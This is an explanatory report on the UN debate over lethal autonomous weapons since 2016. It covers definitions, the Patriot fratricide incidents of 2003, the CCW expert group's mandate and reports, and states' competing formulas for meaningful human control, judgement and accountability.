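# Meaningful human control, human agency and human responsibility in the international debate on autonomous systems since 2016

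## What is an autonomous weapon, and what do control, agency and responsibility mean?

An autonomous weapon is a weapon that selects and attacks targets without further human action after someone activates it. States have discussed such weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014, under a treaty called the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Since 2017 they have done so in the treaty's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). UN documents call the weapons "lethal autonomous weapon systems", or LAWS. Most of the debate is about how much control people must keep over the use of force, which decisions they must make themselves, and who has to answer for the result.

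The weapons in this debate predate it. The US Army first fielded its Patriot air-defence system in 1984. A Patriot battery has a radar, several missile launchers and a control station with a small crew. An officer identifies the objects on the screen and decides whether to engage them, and an assistant fires, according to a presentation from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004). That describes Patriot when the crew makes the decisions, but the system has two modes. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an engineering psychologist who worked on the system for more than 35 years, describes both. In semi-automatic mode, the battery fires only if an operator authorises the engagement, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

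People still act at several points in automatic mode. Beforehand, commanders set the rules of engagement, choose the mode and decide whether the launchers stand at "ready" or "standby". While the radar tracks an object, the crew can bring in outside information about what it might be and can stop the engagement. After launch, they can abort the missile in flight. But once the mode is chosen, nobody has to do anything for the missile to launch.

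### Defining the weapon by what it does

A Patriot in automatic mode comes very close to what the GGE has been trying to describe. The December draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) characterises a LAWS as a combination of weapons and other components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a person intervening in any of the three tasks. The system works out what an object is, chooses it as the target, and attacks it. A weapon can still fit this description if a person sets the target parameters in advance.

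A weapon must perform every listed function to count as autonomous, so each added verb narrows the definition. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* recorded that whether "identify" belonged beside "select and engage" was among the most debated points of the September 2025 session. The wording that the group settled on in September 2026 defines a system by what it can do, not by what it was designed to do, as the chair explained in a meeting (UN automatic transcript).

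A system can fit this description without intelligence, or even AI. In *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of 28 air-defence systems, Bode and Watts (2021) point out that a robot vacuum cleaner is autonomous without being clever. They call a function automated if it runs through a fixed sequence, and autonomous if sensor input determines which of several programmed actions follows. They admit that this distinction is hard to maintain in practice, and they find that both kinds of function cause similar problems for human operators. In 2011 and again in 2017, British military doctrine instead reserved "autonomous" for a system "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". Patriot would not meet that definition, and probably neither would any other system then in service. A House of Lords committee asked the government to bring its definition into line with other countries'.

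The functional description also separates autonomous weapons from remotely piloted drones and decision-support systems. A remotely piloted drone such as the MQ-9 Reaper is not autonomous, because a person still chooses the target and fires, even if from far away. With an autonomous weapon, the person who activates it may not know which target it will hit, or when, or where, as the news outlet Anews explains. A decision-support system is software that proposes targets or actions while a person formally decides. The same software can be decision support in one mode and the core of an autonomous weapon in another. The U.S. Army field manual *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations* describes programs that work out which tracks are hostile and in what order to engage them, and that show the operators the result. Depending on the mode, the system then either carries out the engagements or waits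 for a command.

Such systems are common. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the US advocacy group ARI, lists Patriot alongside the Phalanx ship-defence gun, the Navy's Aegis system and Harpy-class loitering munitions, which fly over an area until they find something to strike. Under defined conditions, all of them can select and engage targets without a person triggering each shot. Bode and Watts count at least 89 militaries that operate some kind of air-defence system.

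### In, on and out of the loop

Soldiers and engineers use three terms to describe a person's role in an attack. A person is *in the loop* if the weapon cannot attack until that person authorises it (Patriot in semi-automatic mode). A person is *on the loop* if the weapon will attack unless that person stops it (Patriot in automatic mode). People are *out of the loop* if nobody supervises the individual attack or could intervene in it.

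The labels are useful, but they describe only a person's place in a sequence, not what the person knows, how much time they have, or whether they have been taught when to distrust the screen. An operator who approves every proposal within two seconds is as much "in the loop" as one who checks each against an independent source. Even the place in the sequence can be unclear. The political scientist Tom Watts told the British Parliament in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)* that a Phalanx in automatic mode can reportedly detect, track and engage incoming missiles without immediate supervision. The ship's crew is then on the loop if someone is watching and could react in time, and out of it otherwise.

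Hawley's experience is the best evidence that the labels can mislead. US air-defence systems had to operate under "positive human control", a phrase nobody had clearly defined, and he found that officials thought little more than "a warm body at the system's control station" was enough to meet the requirement. He concludes that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automated. Bode and Watts argue that, for control to be meaningful, the operator must understand how the system chooses targets, understand the situation, and be able to question what the machine proposes.

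Moving a person further into the loop does not always help either. An essay in War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* argues that having a human in the loop will sometimes be worse than having none, for example when a ship must defend itself at superhuman speed. Hawley, despite his warnings, agrees that a mass missile attack could overwhelm operators who insisted on controlling each shot. The right level of operator control depends a good deal on the circumstances. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's largely automatic operation suitable for heavy missile attacks. But in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews faced nine enemy ballistic missiles amid some 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft, and the panel asked for more operator control.

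This is why much of the debate has moved from loops to *meaningful human control*, a phrase that the British organisation Article 36 introduced in 2013. It has no agreed legal definition, but it stands for the demand that people understand and influence a use of force enough for it to count as their own act. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026) urges the US Department of Defense to adopt the concept.

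### The convention and its expert group

The CCW dates from 1980 and has 128 states parties. It is a framework treaty to which states attach protocols on particular weapons, including existing ones on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Binding rules on autonomous weapons could become another protocol.

States parties to the CCW decide by consensus, so a single objection is enough to stop a proposal, as Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* notes. The UN General Assembly votes instead. In December 2024 it passed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025), a statement by an organisation that campaigns for a treaty. In the CCW, any one of those three opponents could have blocked the text if it was a party. The consensus rule slows everything down, but it also means that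 any agreed text has at least the acquiescence of the states that build these weapons.

The parties meet every year, and about every five years they hold a review conference, which can consider proposals for new protocols. The Fifth Review Conference created the GGE in 2016 after three years of informal expert meetings, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Every state party may take part, and other states, international organisations and non-governmental groups may attend. The group first met in November 2017.

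The GGE cannot make law. It works under a mandate from the states parties and reports back to them by consensus. Its mandate from 2024 was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which let states draft the contents without deciding whether the result would be binding. Its chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, told the preparatory committee for the next review conference that the group had 30 days of formal meetings over three years for this work. The transcript of that meeting, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, also contains his account of the "rolling text", the successive drafts on which the group worked until it adopted its report on 4 September 2026. In November the Seventh Review Conference gave the GGE two more years, with the legal form still undecided.

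### Three rules on attacks

Autonomous weapons already fall under international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in armed conflict. Three of its rules come up constantly in the talks. An example involving a bus, adapted from the *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), helps explain them.

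*Distinction* means that attackers must tell military targets from civilians and civilian objects, and may direct attacks only at military targets. A bus is a lawful target while it carries soldiers to the front, but not once it returns to its ordinary route.

*Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. If the bus with the soldiers has stopped in a crowded market, attacking it may be unlawful even though the bus itself is a legitimate target.

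The rule on *precautions* requires those who plan or carry out an attack to do what is feasible to spare civilians, including verifying the target. Before firing, someone must check as far as possible that the soldiers are still on board, and call off the attack if they have got out.

Autonomy makes these rules harder to follow because a person may activate a weapon while the bus in the example is a lawful target, and the weapon may find it an hour later, when it no longer is. The ICRC therefore wants to limit the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, whose status seldom changes. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems*, asks what the duty to verify requires when a machine picks the target. The duties fall on states, parties to the conflict and individuals, and the GGE's draft says explicitly that machines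 have none. States disagree about how much human control the three rules already require.

### Control, judgement, agency, responsibility, accountability, liability

Delegates and campaigners often use these words as if they came as a set. One incident is enough to pull them apart.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two aircraft of their own side, a British Tornado and then a US Navy F-18, killing three airmen. According to Hawley, after the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted another check before any launch. They had the launchers put on standby, which let a battery stay in automatic mode without firing. Electromagnetic interference then made a false ballistic missile appear on the radar. The tactical director at battalion level, meaning only to prepare, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." But the batteries under him were in automatic mode, so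 the first available launcher fired. The missile's seeker found no ballistic missile and picked up the F-18.

Control is the power to shape what a weapon does by limiting, releasing or stopping it. The director had minimal control, since no launcher could fire before he gave the order. Judgement is a person's assessment of whether an attack is lawful and right in the circumstances, and no one had yet concluded that this track should be attacked. Judgement can also exist without control. The commanders who ordered the standby had judged, correctly, that somebody should check the software's conclusions, but the safeguard they chose gave them no control over the launch. After the second incident, the Air Force took over all authority to engage, so the Patriot crews still operated the equipment but somebody else made the judgement.

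Agency is the capacity to deliberate, decide and act on one's own reasons. The director deliberated and had a reason for his order, but he lacked meaningful control because he did not choose the launch. The crews' case is less clear. They had an override, so on paper they had control, but their training had drilled them in rote procedures and in trusting the system. Hawley writes that they did what this training had taught them, so it is hard to see much agency in their actions.

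A person or state is responsible for an act when the act and its consequences are rightly attributed to them. They are accountable when they have to explain the act to others and face consequences for it. An Army board of inquiry recommended a reprimand for the director because he had not aborted the missile after launch. Hawley thinks the board judged the director in hindsight, and he blames the Army, which had cut training and crew experience after the 1991 Gulf War and kept trusting the automatic mode. Hawley had warned against that in 1992, so he is not a neutral witness, and the board did find that there was enough evidence at the time to stop the missile. But if he is right, the board held the director accountable for a launch for which he bore little of the responsibility.

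Legal liability is narrower than either. It exists where a rule of law imposes a punishment or a duty to pay compensation. A reprimand is neither, so an officer can be accountable to his army without being liable in any court. The three rules above would not settle liability here, since they chiefly protect civilians and the F-18 was a military aircraft of the same side. A state may also be liable when no individual is at fault. The GGE's 2022 report, which Digital Watch quotes, affirms that a state is responsible for every internationally wrongful act it commits, whatever weapon it used. It is harder to hold individuals liable. Human Rights Watch argues that it is difficult to hold an operator criminally liable for the unpredictable actions of a machine that the operator cannot understand, and that civil claims against programmers and developers also face serious obstacles.

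## How did human control and accountability enter the UN talks in 2016 and 2017?

Human control and accountability were part of the Geneva talks before 2016. After the first CCW expert meeting in 2014, Sarah Knuckey identified four issues for future discussion: definitions, human control, accountability and the legal review of new weapons. Just Security's *The International Discussion Continues* (2016), an account of the third meeting by two people who attended, is organised around her list because all four issues were still open. The talks became more formal in 2016 and 2017. Until then, states had held only informal discussions, and the chair had reported on them under his own name. By the end of 2017, they had a formal group with a mandate, and that group had adopted its first report. Every state had to accept the texts this process produced, so their wording about the role of people is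 vaguer than much of what delegates said in the meetings.

### The phrase before 2016

Article 36 introduced the term "meaningful human control" in 2013. States first debated autonomous weapons at the UN that year, prompted by a report to the Human Rights Council from Christof Heyns, then a UN special rapporteur, an independent expert who does not speak for any government. *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (Heyns, 2013) defined "lethal autonomous robotics" in almost exactly the functional terms that states were still refining more than a decade later.

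Heyns's central question was whether it is "inherently wrong to let autonomous machines decide who and when to kill", as quoted by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2013), a coalition of organisations that wants a ban. That question would remain even if a machine obeyed every rule on distinction and proportionality. Heyns also found wide acceptance that the technology needed some form of control beyond existing international law, and he asked every state to adopt a national moratorium.

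Almost two dozen states spoke when the Human Rights Council debated the report in May 2013. According to Digital Watch, the subject moved to the CCW later that year, when the parties told their chair to convene an informal meeting of experts. France took the initiative and also presided, according to *Autonomous Weapon Diplomacy* (Ethics & International Affairs, 2016). The move narrowed the subject, because the Council can look at any killing by a state, including by its police, while the CCW deals with weapons of war. The move was also quick. Human Rights Watch (2016) recalled that, as far as its speaker knew, no government or organisation had mentioned autonomous weapons at the CCW's previous review conference in 2011.

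Wareham (2014), in *Report on Activities*, calls the May 2014 meeting the first multilateral meeting on autonomous weapons. It drew 87 states, and a second meeting in April 2015 drew 90. Delegates referred to meaningful human control throughout both. According to the summary report in the ICRC's *Expert Meeting on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), government experts broadly agreed by early 2016 that people must retain "meaningful", "appropriate" or "effective" control over weapons and the use of force, but it was less clear what followed from that.

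### A recommendation that began with policing

The first UN text of 2016 to use the phrase "meaningful human control" was a report to the Human Rights Council on "the proper management of assemblies", meaning how the authorities should handle demonstrations and other gatherings. Heyns and Maina Kiai, the special rapporteur on the rights to freedom of peaceful assembly and of association, wrote the report, which is dated 4 February. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots quotes one of its recommendations: "Autonomous weapons systems that require no meaningful human control should be prohibited."

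This went further than the UN reports of 2013 and 2014, which had called only for a moratorium. It also used meaningful human control in a new way, to separate weapons that states could have from weapons that they should ban.

It is unclear how many weapons the recommendation would cover. A Patriot battery in automatic mode, described in the previous section, can fire without anyone's permission, but its crew can stop it. Whether it "requires" meaningful control depends on what counts as meaningful, and on whether "requires" refers to the weapon's design or to the orders of the army that uses it. The recommendation bound no one, since two independent experts had made it, but two months later Austria drew the CCW meeting's attention to it.

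### The expert meeting of April 2016

The third CCW meeting of experts ran from 11 to 15 April 2016. Unlike the first two, it could agree by consensus on recommendations for the Fifth Review Conference in December, under a mandate reproduced by UNODA (2016), the UN's disarmament office. Its chair, the German ambassador Michael Biontino, would also submit a report in his personal capacity. The two documents carried very different weight because any party could block a sentence in the recommendations, while Biontino could report the discussion as he understood it.

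Wareham (2016) gives the fullest account of the week in *Report on Activities*. Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, so she was not neutral, but she worked from posted statements and notes taken in the room. She counts 94 countries, 82 of them among the treaty's 123 parties at the time. Biontino opened by saying that views were converging on several points, including that "lethal force should not be delegated to machines without possibility of human intervention". This demand is weaker than it may sound, because a weapon that fires by itself unless somebody stops it would satisfy it.

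Some delegations treated control as a condition that any weapon must meet. The Netherlands announced a new policy on the first day. It would not support deploying weapons that lacked meaningful human control, but it could not support a moratorium either. New Zealand said that states must retain human control over a weapon's critical functions, whether they called it meaningful, appropriate or effective. Cuba wanted a human controller to oversee targeting and attack.

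Others defined the weapon by the absence of control. Japan described a lethal autonomous weapon as one that lacks meaningful human control when it identifies a target and decides to attack, and Poland also preferred a definition based on meaningful control. Richard Moyes of Article 36 proposed the wording "weapons systems with elements of autonomy operating without meaningful human control". Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic expressed the same idea in *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control*, a memorandum for the meeting.

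This kind of definition helps campaigners, because anyone who agrees that people must keep control has then already agreed that these weapons are unacceptable. But the argument then shifts to which real weapons meet the definition, and states with advanced forces could easily answer that none did yet. Sixteen of the states that Wareham names, including France, Israel, Russia, the UK and the US, said that lethal autonomous weapons did not exist yet. The UK added that existing highly automated weapons "are not and should not be part of this discussion". On that view, a government could promise to keep people in control without changing any of the weapons it already had.

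Egypt asked why, if everybody agreed that autonomous weapons did not exist, it was so difficult to ban them in advance. Britain said it was "too soon to ban something we cannot define". Both arguments have some merit. A weapon is easiest to ban before anyone depends on it, but a vaguely defined ban might also cover ship-defence guns and air-defence batteries that many countries rely on. India called the proposed definitions self-serving because, in its view, each was meant either to prohibit these weapons or to whitewash them.

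#### Support for the phrase, and resistance to it

Just Security reports that most states parties embraced "meaningful human control" but left it undefined. This may overstate the support. Wareham, whose campaign wanted the phrase to succeed, says that delegates referred to it throughout the week, but she records only that "several speakers" affirmed the need for it in the opening exchange of views. Delegates who referred to the phrase also did not necessarily want it in a text. Pakistan, which supported a ban, granted that the phrase had gained some traction but said that it did not answer the technological, legal and moral questions, and Russia asked what it meant.

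The United States had its own, older phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", which came from the 2012 Department of Defense directive on autonomy in weapons. The US delegation said that the directive "neither encourages nor prohibits" developing lethal autonomous weapons. It also said it was willing to discuss meaningful human control further, and submitted three pages on what it meant by "judgment". In his opening statement, *U.S. Supports Continued Substantive Discussion of LAWS in the CCW*, Meier (2016) looked forward to discussing the weapons further and identifying recommendations for possible future work.

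Switzerland suggested looking at tasks instead of control. Its working paper described autonomous weapons as systems that can partly or wholly replace a person in carrying out tasks that IHL regulates in the use of force. The approach is attractive because the law already assigns the attacker certain tasks, such as verifying the target, so delegates could ask of each one whether a machine was doing a person's work. New Zealand and Canada spoke well of the approach. Russia, which offered no definition of its own, called the Swiss one "interesting" and recommended discussing it.

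The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2016), a Washington think tank, told the meeting that continued human involvement in lethal force was essential, whichever adjective people used to describe it. By involvement it meant limiting autonomy so that a failure would not become a catastrophe. It did not mean real-time supervision, which people do not have over cruise missiles either. Article 36's *Opening statement on autonomous weapons to CCW expert meeting, April 2016* (2016) likewise held that there could be little reasonable dispute about the need for human control.

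#### Accountability in the same week

States were more willing to endorse accountability, but less precise about it. Just Security lists ten that stressed the importance of a clear framework: Australia, Canada, Israel, the Netherlands, Nicaragua, South Africa, Spain, Switzerland, the UK and the US. Nicaragua wanted a ban and several of the others opposed one, so support for accountability did not follow the main division in the talks. Most states parties mentioned an "accountability chain", but usually they said only "accountability" and did not explain it, although the discussion touched on individuals, commanders and states, for whom the law differs.

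The UK was more specific than most, saying that responsibility lies with the human operator and "flows up the chain of command". Norway was less confident, and warned that weapons which search for, identify and attack targets without human intervention raise concerns about an accountability gap. The disagreement is about whether the operator is involved enough in a particular attack to answer for it. The academic Neha Jain took the delegates through the legal doctrines that might assign responsibility, including command responsibility, recklessness and negligence.

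Norway also linked accountability to control, observing that many core rules of IHL presume that a person exercises judgement when deciding. Brazil made a similar point about the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions that contains many of these rules. It said the protocol seemed to deal with the acts of human beings, and doubted that it was relevant to machines. The ICRC's opening-day statement, *Autonomous weapons* (2016), made the connection in its subtitle, "Decisions to kill and destroy are a human responsibility".

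Article 36 went further and made accountability part of control in its briefing paper *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (Roff and Moyes, 2016). Roff and Moyes wrote it for delegates to the April meeting, and the Future of Life Institute paid for it through a grant to Arizona State University. When Moyes presented the "key elements" of meaningful human control at the meeting, they included a framework for accountability, alongside predictable technology, accurate information and timely human action. On this view, if nobody would have to answer for an attack, then nobody properly controlled it. The Patriot case in the previous section suggests a difficulty, because an army board held an officer accountable even though he had very little control over the launch. Accountability may well be necessary for meaningful control, but it does not guarantee it,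 and Article 36 did not claim that it did.

#### "Appropriate human involvement"

Biontino's draft recommendations circulated on Tuesday morning, while campaigners were still making opening statements in favour of stronger action. He consulted delegations on Wednesday, and they agreed on the text by Friday. It said that the Review Conference "may decide to establish" an open-ended Group of Governmental Experts, which could "explore and agree on possible recommendations on options". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 3, No. 6* (2016) called this unambitious. That criticism seems fair, since the text only raised the possibility of creating a group, which could itself only recommend options.

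According to the recommendations, states' views on "appropriate human involvement" in lethal force and on delegating its use were of "critical importance". Biontino described "appropriate human involvement" as a rapprochement between meaningful human control and appropriate human judgement, while Wareham called the phrase awkward.

The sentence took "appropriate" from the American formula and "human" from both, but replaced the contested noun with a weaker one, since a person can be involved in an attack without controlling it or judging whether it is lawful. The operator whom Hawley described as "a warm body" at the control station was involved. The sentence also imposes no duty to keep people involved. It only records that states have views on the subject and that those views matter. Even so, when states met in September to prepare the Review Conference, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots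 (2016) told them that it agreed the subject was critically important and regarded it as a key topic for the new group.

### What the December mandate contains

The Fifth Review Conference met in Geneva from 12 to 16 December 2016 and created the GGE on its last day. Decision 1 in the United Nations' *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016) established it as an open-ended group on "emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS)", to work "in the context of the objectives and purposes of the Convention". The conference gave the group ten days of meetings in 2017, named Ambassador Amandeep Singh Gill of India as chair, and asked for a report to that year's meeting of the parties.

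Neither Decision 1 nor the paragraph that repeats it later in the document mentions human control, accountability or any other expression for the human role. The word "accountability" does occur in the final declaration, but in a paragraph about the convention's finances. The decision is linked to these subjects only by a clause requiring the group to work "adhering to the agreed recommendations contained in document CCW/CONF.V/2". Those are the April recommendations, and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2017) later explained that they, rather than the decision, contain the subjects for the group to discuss.

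So the human role entered the formal process by reference, as "appropriate human involvement". It is less certain whether accountability entered the same way. Wareham's summary of the recommended topics covers the characteristics of the weapons, a working definition, how the weapons would comply with international law, ethics, regional and global security, the threshold for armed conflict, arms races, proliferation and cyber operations, but does not mention accountability as a separate item. However, her list is a paraphrase and may have left something out, and questions of responsibility fit easily under compliance with the law.

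Because of this indirect route, delegations could cite the recommendations as grounds for discussing human control, but none could claim that the group had a mandate to produce a rule about it. Some states wanted it that way. In the closing session in April, a Russian representative had warned that Russia might withdraw from the consensus if the group became more than a place for discussion.

### 2017: ten days become five

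Many participants at the April 2016 meeting supported giving the GGE about six weeks over 2017 and 2018. The Review Conference granted it ten days for 2017, in two sessions, with the first to be held in April if the money was available by 1 March and otherwise in August. The timing depended on funding because, according to the same document, new UN accounting rules required funds for a meeting to be available 90 days beforehand, and some contributions came in late. According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), neither the April nor the August session took place, for financial reasons. The GGE met for only five days that year, in November.

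Outside pressure grew in the meantime. That summer, Elon Musk and other heads of technology companies warned the CCW in an open letter that autonomous weapons would let wars move faster than people can comprehend. Lawfare (2017) quotes the letter and counts 22 countries that had called for a ban by 16 November 2017, compared with 14 in Wareham's April 2016 count.

Eighty-six countries attended the group's meeting from 13 to 17 November (Teicher, 2017, *Nations debate autonomous weapons systems*). Gill had circulated a "food-for-thought paper" that did not propose rules. The European Union thanked him for the paper's broad array of questions on technology, military effects, law and ethics. Delegations discussed the paper in an interactive session on the Wednesday. Acheson (2017), in *Do killer robots dream of eating sheep?*, found the session useful because delegations could answer each other's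 proposals.

Acheson also reported that a majority of states saw a legally binding instrument as the best option. That is hard to reconcile with Lawfare's count of 22, about a quarter of the countries present. The gap may arise partly because a binding instrument could regulate these weapons without banning them, as the CCW's protocol on mines does for mines, and partly from counting only the states that spoke. The campaigners reported wider agreement on human control. According to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons concludes its work for 2017* (2017), the vast majority of participating states accepted that people must maintain some form of control over weapons. "Some form" leaves the kind and degree of control open, and the ICRC had already found much the same agreement a year and a half earlier.

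#### The working papers

Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2017 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2017) lists ten working papers, including Gill's. None of the titles mentions control, judgement, responsibility or accountability. Titles are weak evidence of what a paper argues, but these indicate that delegations approached the subject in the first formal year through definitions, characteristics, weapons reviews and compliance with the law. Switzerland again submitted its "compliance-based" approach, and Belgium offered a definition.

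Four of the sponsors are especially useful for following the later talks. The table lists the titles of their 2017 papers alongside the positions they took in April 2016, as Wareham and Just Security report them.

| Sponsor | Title of 2017 paper | On the human role, April 2016 | On accountability, April 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*; *Characteristics of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* | Preferred "appropriate levels of human judgment" | Stressed a clear framework |
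| France and Germany | *For consideration by the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* | France would consider such weapons only if they could respect IHL in complex settings; Germany described its legal reviews of weapons | Neither is among the ten states that Just Security lists |
| Russia | *Examination of various dimensions of emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapons systems* (title shortened) | Asked what "meaningful human control" means | Not among the ten |
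| Non-Aligned Movement and other states parties | *General principles on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* | No group position reported; members such as Algeria, Cuba and Pakistan wanted a ban | Nicaragua and South Africa stressed a clear framework |

The Non-Aligned Movement is a large group made up mostly of developing countries. Several of its members had individually called for a ban in 2016, and a joint paper on general principles gave the movement its own text in the formal process. The title of the first American paper is nearly identical to that of the 2012 directive, so the United States was at least starting from its existing framework.

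#### The first report

The group worked through two drafts of its report on 16 and 17 November and adopted the final version on the 17th. The chair's summary of the discussions went into an annex. As in April 2016, this kept the chair's account separate from the short text that everyone had accepted.

Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS finalises report* (2017) lists several of the group's conclusions. IHL applies fully to all weapons systems, including the potential development and use of lethal autonomous ones. Responsibility for deploying any new weapon in armed conflict remains with states. The group's work should not hamper civilian research on intelligent autonomous systems, and states need to assess human-machine interaction further.

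Responsibility was the more firmly stated of the two ideas by the end of the week. The conclusion about it is plain, and hardly anyone could oppose it, since states are already legally responsible for what their armed forces do. It leaves open whether a commander, an operator or an official would also be held responsible, which was what worried Norway.

These conclusions list the human role as a subject for study. The term "human-machine interaction" is broader and more neutral than "control", covering both a crew that checks every target and one that approves whatever the screen shows. Governments that thought the law already required human control could read that requirement into the first conclusion, on IHL, and governments that thought otherwise could also accept it.

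The group recommended ten more days of meetings in 2018 under the same mandate. The parties were due to decide on this on 24 November, a week after the session ended. Keeping the mandate also meant keeping the recommendations it was based on, including "appropriate human involvement" as the agreed description of the human role.

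## Why do states disagree about the words?

Every government could accept "appropriate human involvement" in 2016 because the phrase was vague, but that also made it unworkable as a rule. When the GGE began drafting elements of an instrument in 2024, delegations had to choose a noun (control, judgement or care) and decide whether the word "human" applied to all of it. Five formulas have competed, and although they sound alike, they would commit a government to different things.

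The arguments peaked on 1 September 2026, when the GGE spent most of a day on four paragraphs about the human role. The United Nations (2026) transcripts of that session are unofficial and come from speech-recognition software, so paraphrasing the delegates is safer than quoting them.

### Five formulas

*Meaningful human control* sets a threshold. A government that accepts it promises to give up any weapon that people cannot control well enough, however useful the weapon is. The coalition Stop Killer Robots told the September session that the level of control should always be sufficient and that only the measures for achieving it should vary. Its *Statement on Box V* (2026) describes users' "functional understanding" of the system as a key component of such control. Sweden, Belgium and Peru had all backed the phrase "meaningful human control" and described the later formulas as compromises.

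The United States uses the phrase *appropriate levels of human judgment*, which comes from Directive 3000.09, issued in November 2012 by Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. Developers must design weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise such levels of judgment over the use of force. The directive's stated aim was technical, to "minimize the probability and consequences of failures" that could lead to unintended engagements, as the Federation of American Scientists quoted it at the time. The formula binds only the US Department of Defense, and it sets no minimum, because the appropriate level for a given weapon may be very low. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), a commentary by Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani, takes the directive to mean that people must be able to understand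 a system, intervene in it and override it when necessary. The formula alone does not support that strong a reading, and the US delegation told the GGE in September that intervening in a system's operation is sometimes not feasible.

The Pentagon revised the directive in January 2023, expanding it from 15 pages to 24. The new version added ethical principles, a flowchart of go/no-go decisions and a working group, but no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons, according to Breaking Defense. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered another update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that, as CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports. The deadline, 3 September, fell in the middle of the GGE's final session. A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defence secretary to ask how the department would reduce the risks of a hasty revision, including one that "curtails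 the ability of commanders and operators to exercise human judgement" (Gallego, 2026). Separate US targeting doctrine, approved in April, already discusses future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The directive's phrase "appropriate levels" could cover both human monitoring and a human in the loop.

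The rolling text of May 2025 used *context-appropriate human judgement and control* as a compromise. The chair's background paper on the phrase is listed in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. A government that accepts this formula must keep both judgement and control, but the amount depends on the weapon, the mission and the surroundings. Varella (2025), in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, records that Australia, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Germany, Ireland, the UK and the ICRC supported it at an online consultation that month, while Israel, Russia and the United States opposed it. Human Rights Watch argued that where people may use a weapon should depend on how much control they have over it, whereas the formula makes the control they need depend on the place. A weapon that needs little supervision on the open sea may be used elsewhere once armies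 own it.

In March 2026, the United States proposed the phrase *good faith human judgement and care*, which leaves out control. A government that accepts this wording must have a person judge honestly and act carefully, but need not ensure that the person can influence what the weapon does.

For the final session, the chair suggested the phrase *control and human judgement*. It keeps both nouns, but "human" now modifies only "judgement". The chair paired it with a second sentence, under which people exercise this control directly or indirectly, provided they determine from the attack's anticipated effects that it will comply with IHL. He called the two sentences a package.

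### Vagueness

In May 2025, Russia complained that the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control" was subjective, and the United States said that states meant different things by it. South Korea asked for a footnote or a one-page explanation if the phrase stayed in the text.

The organisation Article 36 answered that such terms are an "overarching shorthand" for the human element. It said that more specific rules must give them content, and that the rolling text was supplying those rules. The US delegation replied that a shorthand would only confuse matters, and that clarity comes from stating precisely the law and the measures that implement it.

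Both sides wanted a list of measures, but they disagreed about whether it should be binding. In September 2026 the United States said it would prefer a long list that each state could draw from, since states have different legal obligations. South Korea, Czechia, India and Israel also saw the measures as examples. The ICRC, Egypt and Ireland wanted them to be mandatory. The ICRC pointed out that the draft set no maximum area or duration for an autonomous weapon's operation, so the measures were already a bare minimum. Whether the measures are mandatory matters for Article 36's defence of the phrase, because if the heading takes its meaning from the measures below it and a government may skip any of them, the heading commits that government to very little. Ireland warned that if states weakened both the heading and the list, the text would only restate existing law.

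Supporters can also say that other legal standards are general. The rule on proportionality, for example, forbids "excessive" civilian harm without giving a number. The United States itself wanted the GGE's text to refer to what is "feasible" and to judgements made "in good faith", and Mako and Al-Thani note that it presents "appropriate" as deliberately flexible. Washington therefore cannot easily object to generality as such. Its better argument is that "feasible" already appears in IHL and in two of the CCW's own protocols, so armed forces have had years to work out what it requires, while "meaningful control" has no such history.

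Ukraine told the session that leaving a term undefined can be a deliberate strategy if states choose it knowingly. It also cited the "reasonable military commander", a standard that the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia developed and that later practice has reaffirmed. This is a good precedent for an open standard whose meaning develops over time. But judges apply such a standard after an attack, years after engineers needed to know what to build. Mako and Al-Thani see a similar weakness in the American formula, which they warn could become "more formal than substantive" without minimum review procedures, systems that people can understand and stricter control for high-risk functions.

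### Constant supervision

Israel's main objection was that presenting "human judgement and control" as a single concept may lead people to think that someone must control the system throughout its operation. Israel granted that other readings are possible.

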